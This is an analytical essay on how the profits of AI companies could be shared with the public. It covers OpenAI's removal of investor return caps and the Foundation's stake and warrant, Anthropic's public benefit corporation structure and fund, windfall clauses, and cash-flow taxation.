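The Foundation's warrant gives it the right to buy more shares at a set price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years", but does not say how much. A tenfold rise over 15 years is 16.6 percent a year.

The words "after 15 years" leave some doubt about when the price has to be that high. Not For Private Gain takes them to mean that the price must rise tenfold within 15 years. But OpenAI also says that the number of extra shares depends on how far the price exceeds the set price when the warrant expires, which suggests that only the price in October 2040 matters. If the shares reached 20 times their starting price in 2033 and fell back to eight times by 2040, the Foundation would get extra shares under the first reading but none if only the final price counts.

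At the end of 2025 the Foundation held OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to its latest tax filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant.

We can estimate the warrant's size from that value with the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options. We assume a set price ten times the October 2025 price and a safe interest rate of 4 percent. If the share price typically moves by 60 percent in a year, the right to buy one share is worth about half as much as the share, and the warrant would cover about 10 percent of the company. If the price typically moves by 40 percent, each right is worth only about a fifth of a share, and the warrant would have to cover nearly a quarter of the company. In a windfall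 so large that the set price hardly mattered, the Foundation's 26 percent would become about 33 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, before other share sales diluted it. These are rough guesses, since whoever valued the warrant may have made quite different assumptions.

*Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but a delay might stop the share price from reaching the target in time. The concern is reasonable, though the old right to above-cap profits had a similar fault.

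### OpenAI's reasons

Altman's argument that caps made less sense in a world with many good AGI companies is a weak reason to remove them from existing investments. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits low, its investors will never reach their caps, so they lose nothing by keeping them. If profits go far beyond the caps, OpenAI will have made the kind of windfall the caps were meant for, however many rivals it has.

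Competition matters more when a company needs new money. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in Anthropic will want OpenAI to offer a lower price or a very high cap. Employees can make the same comparison when a rival offers them a job. OpenAI said the new structure would help it attract talent as well as capital.

OpenAI needed capital. The Deep Dive (2026), reporting on leaked accounts, put its 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), and by July it reportedly had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that the October agreement lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. It is hard to believe that OpenAI could have raised such sums from people who viewed their investment in the spirit of a donation.

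OpenAI also wanted the nonprofit to have money sooner. Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received most of its money only after investors and employees had reached their caps, and OpenAI, which is losing $20 billion a year, has no profits to share. Shares are more useful in the meantime because the Foundation can sell them or borrow against them. Early funding also matters because AI safety research is much more useful before a dangerous system exists than after.

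The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reports that it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and that by early December 2026 it had approved another $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million. That $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the Foundation's assets. The nonprofit could perhaps have raised $25 billion by selling a small part of its claim to above-cap profits and keeping the rest. Its need for early money explains why it would want some ordinary shares, but not why it should have given up all profits above the caps to get them.

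### Whether the old investors' caps had to go

The critics' best argument is that removing caps in 2025 could not have encouraged investments that Microsoft and the first-round investors had already made in 2019, 2021 and 2023. These investors had accepted caps, so they did not need returns above them as a reward for risk.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI might have had to sell uncapped shares to new investors, but argues that this did not require giving past investors hundreds of billions of dollars in value "in exchange for nothing". OpenAI could have sold new ordinary shares and left the old caps in place.

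Suppose new investors had bought the right to 20 percent of everything OpenAI ever paid out, while the old claims stayed capped at $272 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the new investors would get $400 billion, the old investors and employees about $267 billion, and the nonprofit more than $1.3 trillion. If the nonprofit instead held 26 percent of the company, diluted by the same sale, it would get about $416 billion.

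The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes at length, similarly points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. It calls OpenAI perhaps one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history. That description makes sense if one counts what the nonprofit was entitled to before, even though it has $130 billion.

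OpenAI's defenders can answer that some investors had refused to pay for capped shares. SoftBank had promised money in March 2025, and its approval of $22.5 billion that autumn depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Sherwood News reported that OpenAI finished the restructuring before a year-end deadline. If it had missed the deadline, it could have lost the SoftBank money and ruined its already strained partnership with Microsoft. Other investors might have asked for refunds.

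Mowshowitz finds the threat of refunds absurd, because people who had bought when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion were unlikely to want their money back when it was worth $500 billion. His argument is persuasive for money OpenAI already had, but less so for SoftBank, which could have withheld money that OpenAI was counting on. Investors who paid a price that assumed the caps would go also have a fair claim to uncapped shares. Neither point supports giving uncapped shares to the people who invested while the caps were in force.

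Microsoft's veto over changes to the old partnership better explains why its own cap was removed. OpenAI might have wanted to uncap only its new investors, but Microsoft had no reason to agree. Microsoft could also cite its concessions, such as giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

But Microsoft received much more than its shares in return for those concessions. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's veto may have made it sensible for the nonprofit to accept a bad bargain, but it doesn't show that Microsoft needed or deserved the extra money as compensation for risk.

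Some people at OpenAI thought critics were exaggerating how unusual the new structure was. Aidan McLaughlin, an employee, joked that OpenAI now had the same "greedy corporate structure" as Anthropic, Coursera, Change.org and the clothing company Patagonia. Mowshowitz replied that Patagonia's profits all go to charitable causes and that a nonprofit owns all of Change.org. The reply is fair, though neither company has to raise $100 billion from outside investors.

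The nonprofit's directors voted unanimously for the exchange, with advice from independent financial advisers, and both attorneys general let it proceed, so calling it theft goes too far, at least in the ordinary legal sense. But the people the nonprofit exists to benefit had no vote, and most of its directors now also sit on the company's board. Whether those beneficiaries got a fair price for the above-cap profits depends on what those profits were worth.

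### Comparing the old claim with 26 percent

Let V be everything OpenAI eventually pays to its owners, and let C be the total of all the caps. With the nonprofit's reported 2 percent share of payouts below the caps, the two claims are:

old claim = 0.02 × V, if V is no more than C

old claim = V − 0.98 × C, if V is more than C

new claim = 0.26 × V

The nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its new shares only when V − 0.98C is greater than 0.26V, which happens once V passes about 1.32 times C.

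Mowshowitz reports that the financial columnist Matt Levine estimated C at about $272 billion. The figures from the Musk lawsuit give almost the same total. Investors and employees could receive $261 billion under the 2023 terms, which rises to $273 billion after the first increase in Microsoft's cap. With Levine's figure, the break-even value, at which the old and new claims are worth the same, is about $360 billion. If every cap rose by 20 percent a year for ten years, C would reach $1.68 trillion and the break-even value would be about $2.2 trillion.

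| Total paid to owners | Old claim, caps total $272 billion | Old claim, caps total $1.68 trillion | New claim, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $360 billion | $93 billion | $7 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $233 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $550 billion | $572 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $29.2 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

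The $1.68 trillion total is probably too high. If the cap rose only on Microsoft's 2023 investment, C would be about $570 billion after ten increases, and the break-even value would be about $760 billion.

The last row of the table comes from models by the economist Anton Korinek, which put the worldwide value of AGI between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. The journalist Garrison Lovely applied Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share and got a value of $30.9 trillion for the company. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of this and the nonprofit nearly all of it. Mowshowitz, who quotes the estimate, calls the calculation "deeply silly", partly because each additional dollar of profit is worth less than the one before. Even a small chance of such an outcome can account for much of what the old claim was worth, though it would be a mistake to treat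 $30.9 trillion as a forecast.

For example, suppose OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and its investors required a return of 15 percent a year. OpenAI would then have to be worth about $2 trillion on average in 2035. If it were certain to pay out $2.02 trillion that year, and every cap had risen, the nonprofit would have received about $370 billion under the old terms and $525 billion with its 26 percent stake, so it would have been right to take the shares.

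The average payout could be the same in a less certain future. Suppose OpenAI has a 60 percent chance of paying out $200 billion, a 30 percent chance of $2 trillion, a 9 percent chance of $6 trillion and a 1 percent chance of $76 trillion. The 26 percent stake is still worth $525 billion on average, but the old claim is worth about $1.24 trillion if every cap rises, or $1.8 trillion if none do. Even without the $76 trillion outcome, the old claim is worth more, at roughly $500 billion compared with $330 billion for the stake.

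The old claim does better in this example because it was in effect a call option, so it could have considerable value even when OpenAI was worth less than C. In October 2025 money, the nonprofit's loss in the uncertain example is between $177 billion and $314 billion. Mowshowitz puts the real loss at more than $250 billion and thinks one could argue for over $500 billion. The lower figure is plausible on these numbers, but the higher one would require the old claim to have been worth more than $630 billion, which is impossible if the whole company was worth only $500 billion.

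These figures leave out money that OpenAI has raised since. If it had raised March's $122 billion on the 6x terms it gave Microsoft in 2023, even without annual increases, that would have added $732 billion to C. The break-even value would then rise from $360 billion to about $1.33 trillion, slightly more than investors thought OpenAI was worth in November 2026. The nonprofit's claim could have kept moving further out of reach even with the caps in place. But selling ordinary shares also reduces the Foundation's 26 percent.

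The warrant would narrow the gap in the largest outcomes. On the rough estimates above, it might raise the Foundation's share of a $30.9 trillion company from $8 trillion to about $9 trillion to $12 trillion, still at least $17 trillion less than it would have had under the old caps.

The nonprofit might also have preferred the new terms because it expected money to be worth much less after AGI. A charity could then reasonably trade a huge sum in that world for a smaller one now. But the people who received the above-cap profits in exchange should not have valued them very highly either, so the nonprofit could have asked them for a larger stake. Not For Private Gain sensibly compares the combined value of the shares and the warrant with the expected value of the old claim, using the forecasts that OpenAI showed its investors. It would have welcomed a match but thought this unlikely.

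### OpenAI's value in late 2026

Deutscher reported that investors sent OpenAI $11 billion on 6 November 2026, in a round that could reach $20 billion and valued the company at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had trouble filling the rest and had extended the round by 2 December, according to Pritchard (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*.

At that price, 26 percent of OpenAI would be worth $325 billion, but the Foundation's percentage will have fallen unless it received or bought new shares. If the March investors paid a price between the October 2025 and November 2026 prices, their $122 billion would have reduced the Foundation's stake to between 21 and 23.5 percent. That stake would now be worth roughly $260 billion to $290 billion, about twice its value when the Foundation received it.

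The warrant has also become more likely to pay. The company is worth two and a half times what it was in October 2025, but some of that increase came from selling new shares, so the share price has probably slightly more than doubled. The price would now have to rise by 11 or 12 percent a year to reach ten times its starting level by October 2040. Many investors would require a higher return than that from a company like OpenAI, and the price could rise that much without AGI.

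The details of the warrant may become public when OpenAI sells shares on the stock market, because buyers will want to know how many more shares the company might have to issue. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public offering (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). It said an offering might be some way off because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would come at an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). The company now plans to list in 2027.

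### The limit on Microsoft's revenue share

Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and also receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI pays this percentage whether or not it makes a profit, so every dollar paid reduces what is left for the Foundation and the other owners.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that the payments would continue until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms so that the payments would run through 2030 at the same percentage, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, but "subject to a total cap" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft did not disclose the cap, but in May The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person who knew the terms. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (Palyekar, 2026).

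The earlier agreement had no such limit, and the new one could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. By that estimate, OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion without the limit. Microsoft loses less than the full $97 billion because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It also no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The new agreement also protects Microsoft if AGI arrives early, which could have ended the payments well before 2030 under the October terms.

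Microsoft therefore agreed to a new cap on one of its claims six months after OpenAI removed the cap on another. This makes it harder to argue that large investors won't accept caps in a competitive market, though a cap on revenue payments matters much less to them than a cap on the returns on their shares. If OpenAI made a profit of $12 trillion a year, it could pay the whole $38 billion from little more than one day's profit. Microsoft's 27 percent share of the annual profit, before dilution, would be $3.2 trillion.

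## What a public benefit corporation limits and what it leaves open

When OpenAI removed its caps on investor returns, its business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form Anthropic already used. PBC law constrains how directors make decisions but does not limit how much shareholders can receive.

### The Delaware statute

Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some group or interest other than its shareholders. The definition is broad enough to include art, religion and medicine, and helping one small town might qualify.

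The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects. A board that nearly always favoured shareholders could still claim to have balanced all three.

It would be hard to prove that such a board had breached its duties. Directors satisfy their duties when balancing the interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with $1 billion of stock may vote against a donation that would reduce the stock's value. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the interests have not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages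 for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

Directors owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to help. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2 percent. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders would need 2 percent, or about $25 billion of stock at the November 2026 valuation. Anthropic is listed, so about 23,000 shares would be enough at late-November prices. Going public made it far easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors but did not make those suits easier to win.

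A PBC must tell its shareholders at least every two years how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring success. The company does not have to publish the results or have an outsider check them unless its charter or bylaws require it.

PBC status mainly gives directors more freedom. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors' duty to shareholders would have required them to sell even if they had distrusted Musk as an owner. The directors of a PBC could have considered the sale's effect on public debate and might have refused.

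### A company with $1 trillion of profit

Suppose a listed PBC earns $1 trillion a year after tax, and its charter says its purpose is to benefit humanity. An early investor put in $10 million and now owns half a percent of the company.

| Given away each year | Left for shareholders | Early investor's share | Multiple of the original stake, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 trillion | $5 billion | 500x |
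| $100 billion | $900 billion | $4.5 billion | 450x |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | 250x |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0 | 0x |

The directors could probably defend any of the first three choices. If they gave nothing away, they could argue that the company already benefits humanity by selling cheap medicines and good tutoring. They must inform themselves, consider the interests on each side and write the report, but they don't have to donate anything.

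If the directors gave away half the profits, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, even though that would be only one five-millionth of a company worth $10 trillion. But the shareholder would have to show that no sensible person would approve of the gift, which would be difficult when the charter names humanity as the beneficiary and shareholders are still getting $500 billion a year. Giving away all the profits every year would be much riskier, since balancing shareholders' interests against the public benefit presumably means leaving shareholders something. Delaware's courts have said so little about PBCs that nobody can be sure whether the limit is closer to 60 percent or 95 percent.

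If the directors gave nothing, hardly anyone could challenge them in court. The girl in the Azerbaijani village has no standing to sue, even though she is part of humanity. A charity could buy $2 million of shares and sue for larger donations, but the lenient test that protects directors who give generously would also protect directors who give nothing.

Shareholders' votes are a bigger obstacle to generosity than their lawsuits. If investors value the company at ten times what it pays them, giving away half its $1 trillion annual profit would cut its value from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. Someone who bought control at that price and stopped the donations could double their money. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, so they might soon replace a board that gave away $500 billion a year. Shareholders can also help end the company's PBC status. Delaware dropped its special voting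 requirement for this in 2020, and it now ordinarily takes only a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of the shares.

### Anthropic's shares and votes

Anthropic has changed who gets to vote. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, it gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". It has five classes of shares:

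| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Ordinary |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
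| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders therefore decide those three seats through their single Class F share. Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, according to the S-1 (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

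This removes much of the pressure on a generous board. If the Trust's four directors voted to give away half of a $1 trillion profit, investors couldn't replace them, and nobody could buy enough Class A stock to take over. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law about investors' power over the company. The founders' share makes an investor veto much less likely because it outvotes all the public's shares together. The founders' share would lapse if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remained in the company that holds it, but the Trust would still choose most of the board.

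The founders are a more plausible check on the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they and the employees can together overrule it. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members, who choose their own successors, are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. They may well take the public's interests seriously, but there is no way to know how much of a windfall they would want to share.

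None of this limits shareholders' returns. Class A and Class N shares differ only in voting and conversion rights, and Anthropic describes no ceiling on what either can earn. Mowshowitz reports that there will be no dividends, but retained profits make the shares more valuable, and shareholders can sell them.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, kept the same structure and added text on AI safety and the third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts revenue for the quarter at $17.0 billion and the operating loss at $567 million. So the company's directors do not yet have huge profits to balance against other interests.

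Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic does not fully maximise profits, but thinks it understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Such warnings mainly protect the company by making it harder for investors to claim later that they were misled, and don't commit it to anything for the public. OpenAI's investors agreed in 2019 that its mission came before their returns, whereas Anthropic commits itself only to balancing the two.

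The offering went ahead on these terms at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had advertised. Seven companies, most of them suppliers, also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale. Axios had thought that PBC status might lead some investors to pay less. It may have, since nobody can know what shares in an identical company without that status would have sold for. But investors would surely not have paid so much if they had expected the directors to give away half the profits.

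### A fund that can grow with the share price

On 18 October, Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund, which received 5 percent of the company's shares. The board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises another 50 percent, starting from the offering price, so the first milestone is $124.50. To prevent a brief spike from counting, the price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, as Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) explains.

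If the share price rose 80-fold, it would pass ten milestones. The board could raise the Fund's stake to about 22 percent by adding the full 2 percent each time, and everyone else would then own about 18 percent less of the company than they otherwise would have. Someone who bought at $83 would still make 80 times their money. The Fund could give the public a large part of an AGI windfall, but it would not cap anyone's return.

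The board doesn't have to add anything to the Fund, which is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. The board also decides where the money goes until it approves another arrangement. According to the S-1, the shares "may be transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's warrant belongs to a separate charity. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular populations. That is a sensible reason, but the same freedom would let a later board give very little. Anthropic has promised more details of the Fund's governance in the coming months.

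### Stricter duties at OpenAI, and none at xAI

OpenAI Group, the PBC that now runs OpenAI's business, has a stricter charter than Anthropic's. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission, a condition that the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on, according to Not For Private Gain. If delaying a dangerous model by six months would cost $50 billion in profit, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss, while Anthropic's could weigh it against the danger.

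People other than shareholders can also enforce OpenAI's rules. The nonprofit appoints the directors and can dismiss them, and the attorneys general can step in if the nonprofit neglects its duties. The attorneys general must also receive 21 days' notice of any change to the company's stated mission. This oversight is weaker because all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, and because two-thirds of the shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the board in any year.

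The special rule does not cover other conflicts between mission and profit. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for leaving out lobbying. The rule presumably leaves out dividends and most donations as well, so the directors may weigh mission against profit in those decisions as they would at any other PBC. If OpenAI's safety committee approved a model that went on to earn $1 trillion a year, the rule would have no further effect on who received the money.

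Musk's company xAI shows how little PBC status can matter without such supervision. It started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it, which OpenAI could not do without first telling two attorneys general. The change may have made little difference to how xAI behaved, but people who had been reassured by the original status had no say in the decision and, for more than a year, little chance of knowing about it.

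### The founders' promises

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. This pledge is separate from the company's PBC status because it concerns the founders' own money. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and most of their shares may be locked up for up to a year.

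The pledges morally oblige the founders to follow through, and breaking them might damage the founders' reputations. But the founders' heirs aren't bound, nor are other owners such as Amazon and Google, which together hold 28 percent of the outstanding stock.

The pledges also don't cap what the founders can make. Each founder has about 240 million shares. If Anthropic were worth $120 trillion and had issued no more stock, each founder's shares would be worth about $1.6 trillion. After giving away 80 percent, each would still have about $320 billion. They would also keep control, because the Class F share carries a majority of the general vote however few other shares they own. This is a serious gap for someone who worries mainly about the political power of very rich people.

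The promise still deserves to be taken seriously. If the founders keep it, about $9 trillion would go to charity in that example, and few owners of large companies have promised anything similar. Employees have made pledges too, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. Canelakes cites an estimate that these matching shares would be worth roughly $53 billion at $95 each, or about 3 percent of the company. The match therefore comes partly at other shareholders' expense, which the founders' pledge does not.

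### Whether flexible duties are enough

Supporters of PBCs can argue that nobody knows what the public will need from an AGI company, and a cap can only move money from investors to someone else. The directors of a PBC could delay a dangerous model, give away a vaccine design during a pandemic or support workers who had lost their jobs. They could also share access to the system itself, which may matter more than cash if AGI makes money much less useful. OpenAI's experience also suggests that a cap set in 2019 may be changed or removed before investors' returns reach it.

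The law protects directors who want to do these things from shareholders who would rather have the money. Anthropic's directors are better protected than most because the Trust supports them.

But protection helps only if directors want to be generous. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". At a company with $1 trillion in annual profit, each additional 1% given away costs shareholders $10 billion. The directors may own shares, and the company's competitors may be giving away nothing. A duty that lets directors donate nothing or half the profits does little to constrain them when the temptation to keep the money is greatest. Critics who say such a duty limits nothing are close to right about the division of profits, though less so about safety at OpenAI, where outsiders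 can enforce it.

Uncertainty is a good reason to let directors decide when to release a model, but a weaker reason to leave the division of money open, because a formula can deal with profits of any size. PBC law lets a company write such a formula into its charter, or add a cap. Anthropic already has most of a formula in the milestones for its Fund. If it made the 2 percent additions compulsory, investors would know in advance that a tenfold rise in the share price would dilute them by about 9 percent, and the board would still be free to decide how to spend the money.

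## Windfall clauses, taxes and public stakes

The public can share in an AGI windfall even if investors' returns are not capped. A company can promise to give away part of its future profits, or a government can tax those profits or own some of the shares. Most of these arrangements would still let an early investor make tens of thousands of times their money, and some would discourage people from backing companies that never come near AGI.

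### Profits as a share of world output

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the phrase into a detailed proposal. An AI company would sign a binding contract, well before it had any real prospect of enormous profits, to give some of them away if they came. What it owed each year would depend on its pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the thresholds would rise as the world economy grew. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration:

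| Part of the year's profit | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total, it owes about $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

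The 1 percent bracket would raise little money, but it would give everyone some practice while the sums were small. It would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

The company that earns a tenth of today's world output, or $12 trillion a year, would owe about $2.2 trillion, or 18 percent of its earnings. The early investor with half a percent of the shares would receive $49 billion a year instead of $60 billion. Because the company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, the investor would still receive 4,900 times the original stake every year.

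### What signing costs

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge an ordinary company's promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, even if giving away $488 billion might later seem to betray the shareholders. They compare the promise with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but they were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

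*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost of signing for a company in 2019 that has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting at 10 percent a year gives $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. The paper's formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could have afforded either amount.

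Signing the clause would cost a leading AI company far more now. If the company had a 3 percent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2036, the expected cost would be about $62 billion, or 5 percent of OpenAI's value in November 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved. The argument that the clause is cheap because a windfall is unlikely was good in 2020, but it is much weaker for today's leading AI companies.

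### Whether companies would sign, and then pay

O'Keefe and colleagues think a company might sign a windfall clause to win goodwill, attract staff or protect itself from governments. They cite a study in which firms known for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages. This is probably a poor guide to AI researchers, because employers compete for them with very high pay. Protection from governments is a better reason. If a company expects politicians to tax or seize much of its windfall anyway, a voluntary promise may cost it little extra and bring good publicity years before it has to pay. But a government could still impose the tax after the company signs. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, suggest reducing what the company owes under the clause if that amount and its taxes together exceed some limit.

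A company that has signed a windfall clause may look for ways to avoid paying. It could book its profits in a subsidiary, so the contract would have to count the profits of the whole group, wherever it earned them. It could also try to pay everything out as dividends first, but American law requires it to set aside what it owes before paying shareholders.

A signatory could also sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the technology was worth to them. This works if everyone already knows what the technology is worth. Suppose instead that the signatory sells an unfinished system for $1 trillion. It would owe at most $8.8 billion, and the buyer could go on to earn $12 trillion a year and owe nothing. The contract could require any buyer to sign too, but it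 couldn't stop the researchers from leaving to start a new company.

The hardest case is a company that refuses to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause probably can't solve this alone. OpenAI's caps also show that a company may not need to break its promise if it can persuade the charity it owes to accept something else.

Paying in shares is one way to make the promise harder to escape. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a company could issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a threshold. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works much like this. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund does too, except that its board can decline to add the shares.

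Someone also has to decide how to spend the money. In 1946 a mining company in the Belgian Congo, which had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making distributors accountable to the people they are supposed to help by letting the public elect some of them or giving individuals the right to sue. They would also give companies some influence over the spending, since otherwise they might not sign. This is a compromise, because one aim is to stop a few companies from deciding how the money is spent.

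Many people would prefer elected governments to tax the windfall and spend it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a windfall clause as a middle way between taxation and philanthropy, which can be inconsistent. The clause's main advantage over a national tax is that the money can cross borders. If distributors shared $2.2 trillion a year equally among 8 billion people, each person would get about $270 a year.

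### A tax that also pays for failures

An ordinary tax on profits takes a share of every gain but doesn't refund the same share of every loss. The start-up with a 5 percent chance of returning 81x is just worth backing at a required return of 15 percent a year. With a 60 percent tax on gains and no relief for losses, a success would return 33x after tax. Investors would then get back an average of $1.65 for each dollar, less than the $4.05 they need, so they would not invest.

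In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown described a way round this. The state pays a fixed share of what investors put in and takes the same share of whatever comes out. Economists call this a cash-flow tax, and it makes the state a silent partner. At 60 percent, the $10 million investment looks like this:

| | No tax | Investor's part | State's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |
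| Received if the company fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Received in ordinary success | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Received if profits equal a tenth of world output | $600 billion | $240 billion | $360 billion |

The investor makes 5x in the ordinary success and 60,000x in the AGI case, the same as without the tax. The odds haven't changed either, so any investment worth making before the tax is still worth making.

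On average, the state gains only from investments that return more than the required rate. If that rate is 15 percent a year for both investors and the state, and a project is expected to return exactly that, the state's $6 million grows to an average of $24.3 million in ten years, which only compensates it for waiting and bearing the risk. With AGI, the $6 million would become $360 billion.

The investor also has $6 million left to invest elsewhere. If equally good start-ups were available, the investor could back more of them and end up with as much money as before. But nobody can buy unlimited early shares in the company that builds AGI, so in practice the state would get 60 percent of that gain.

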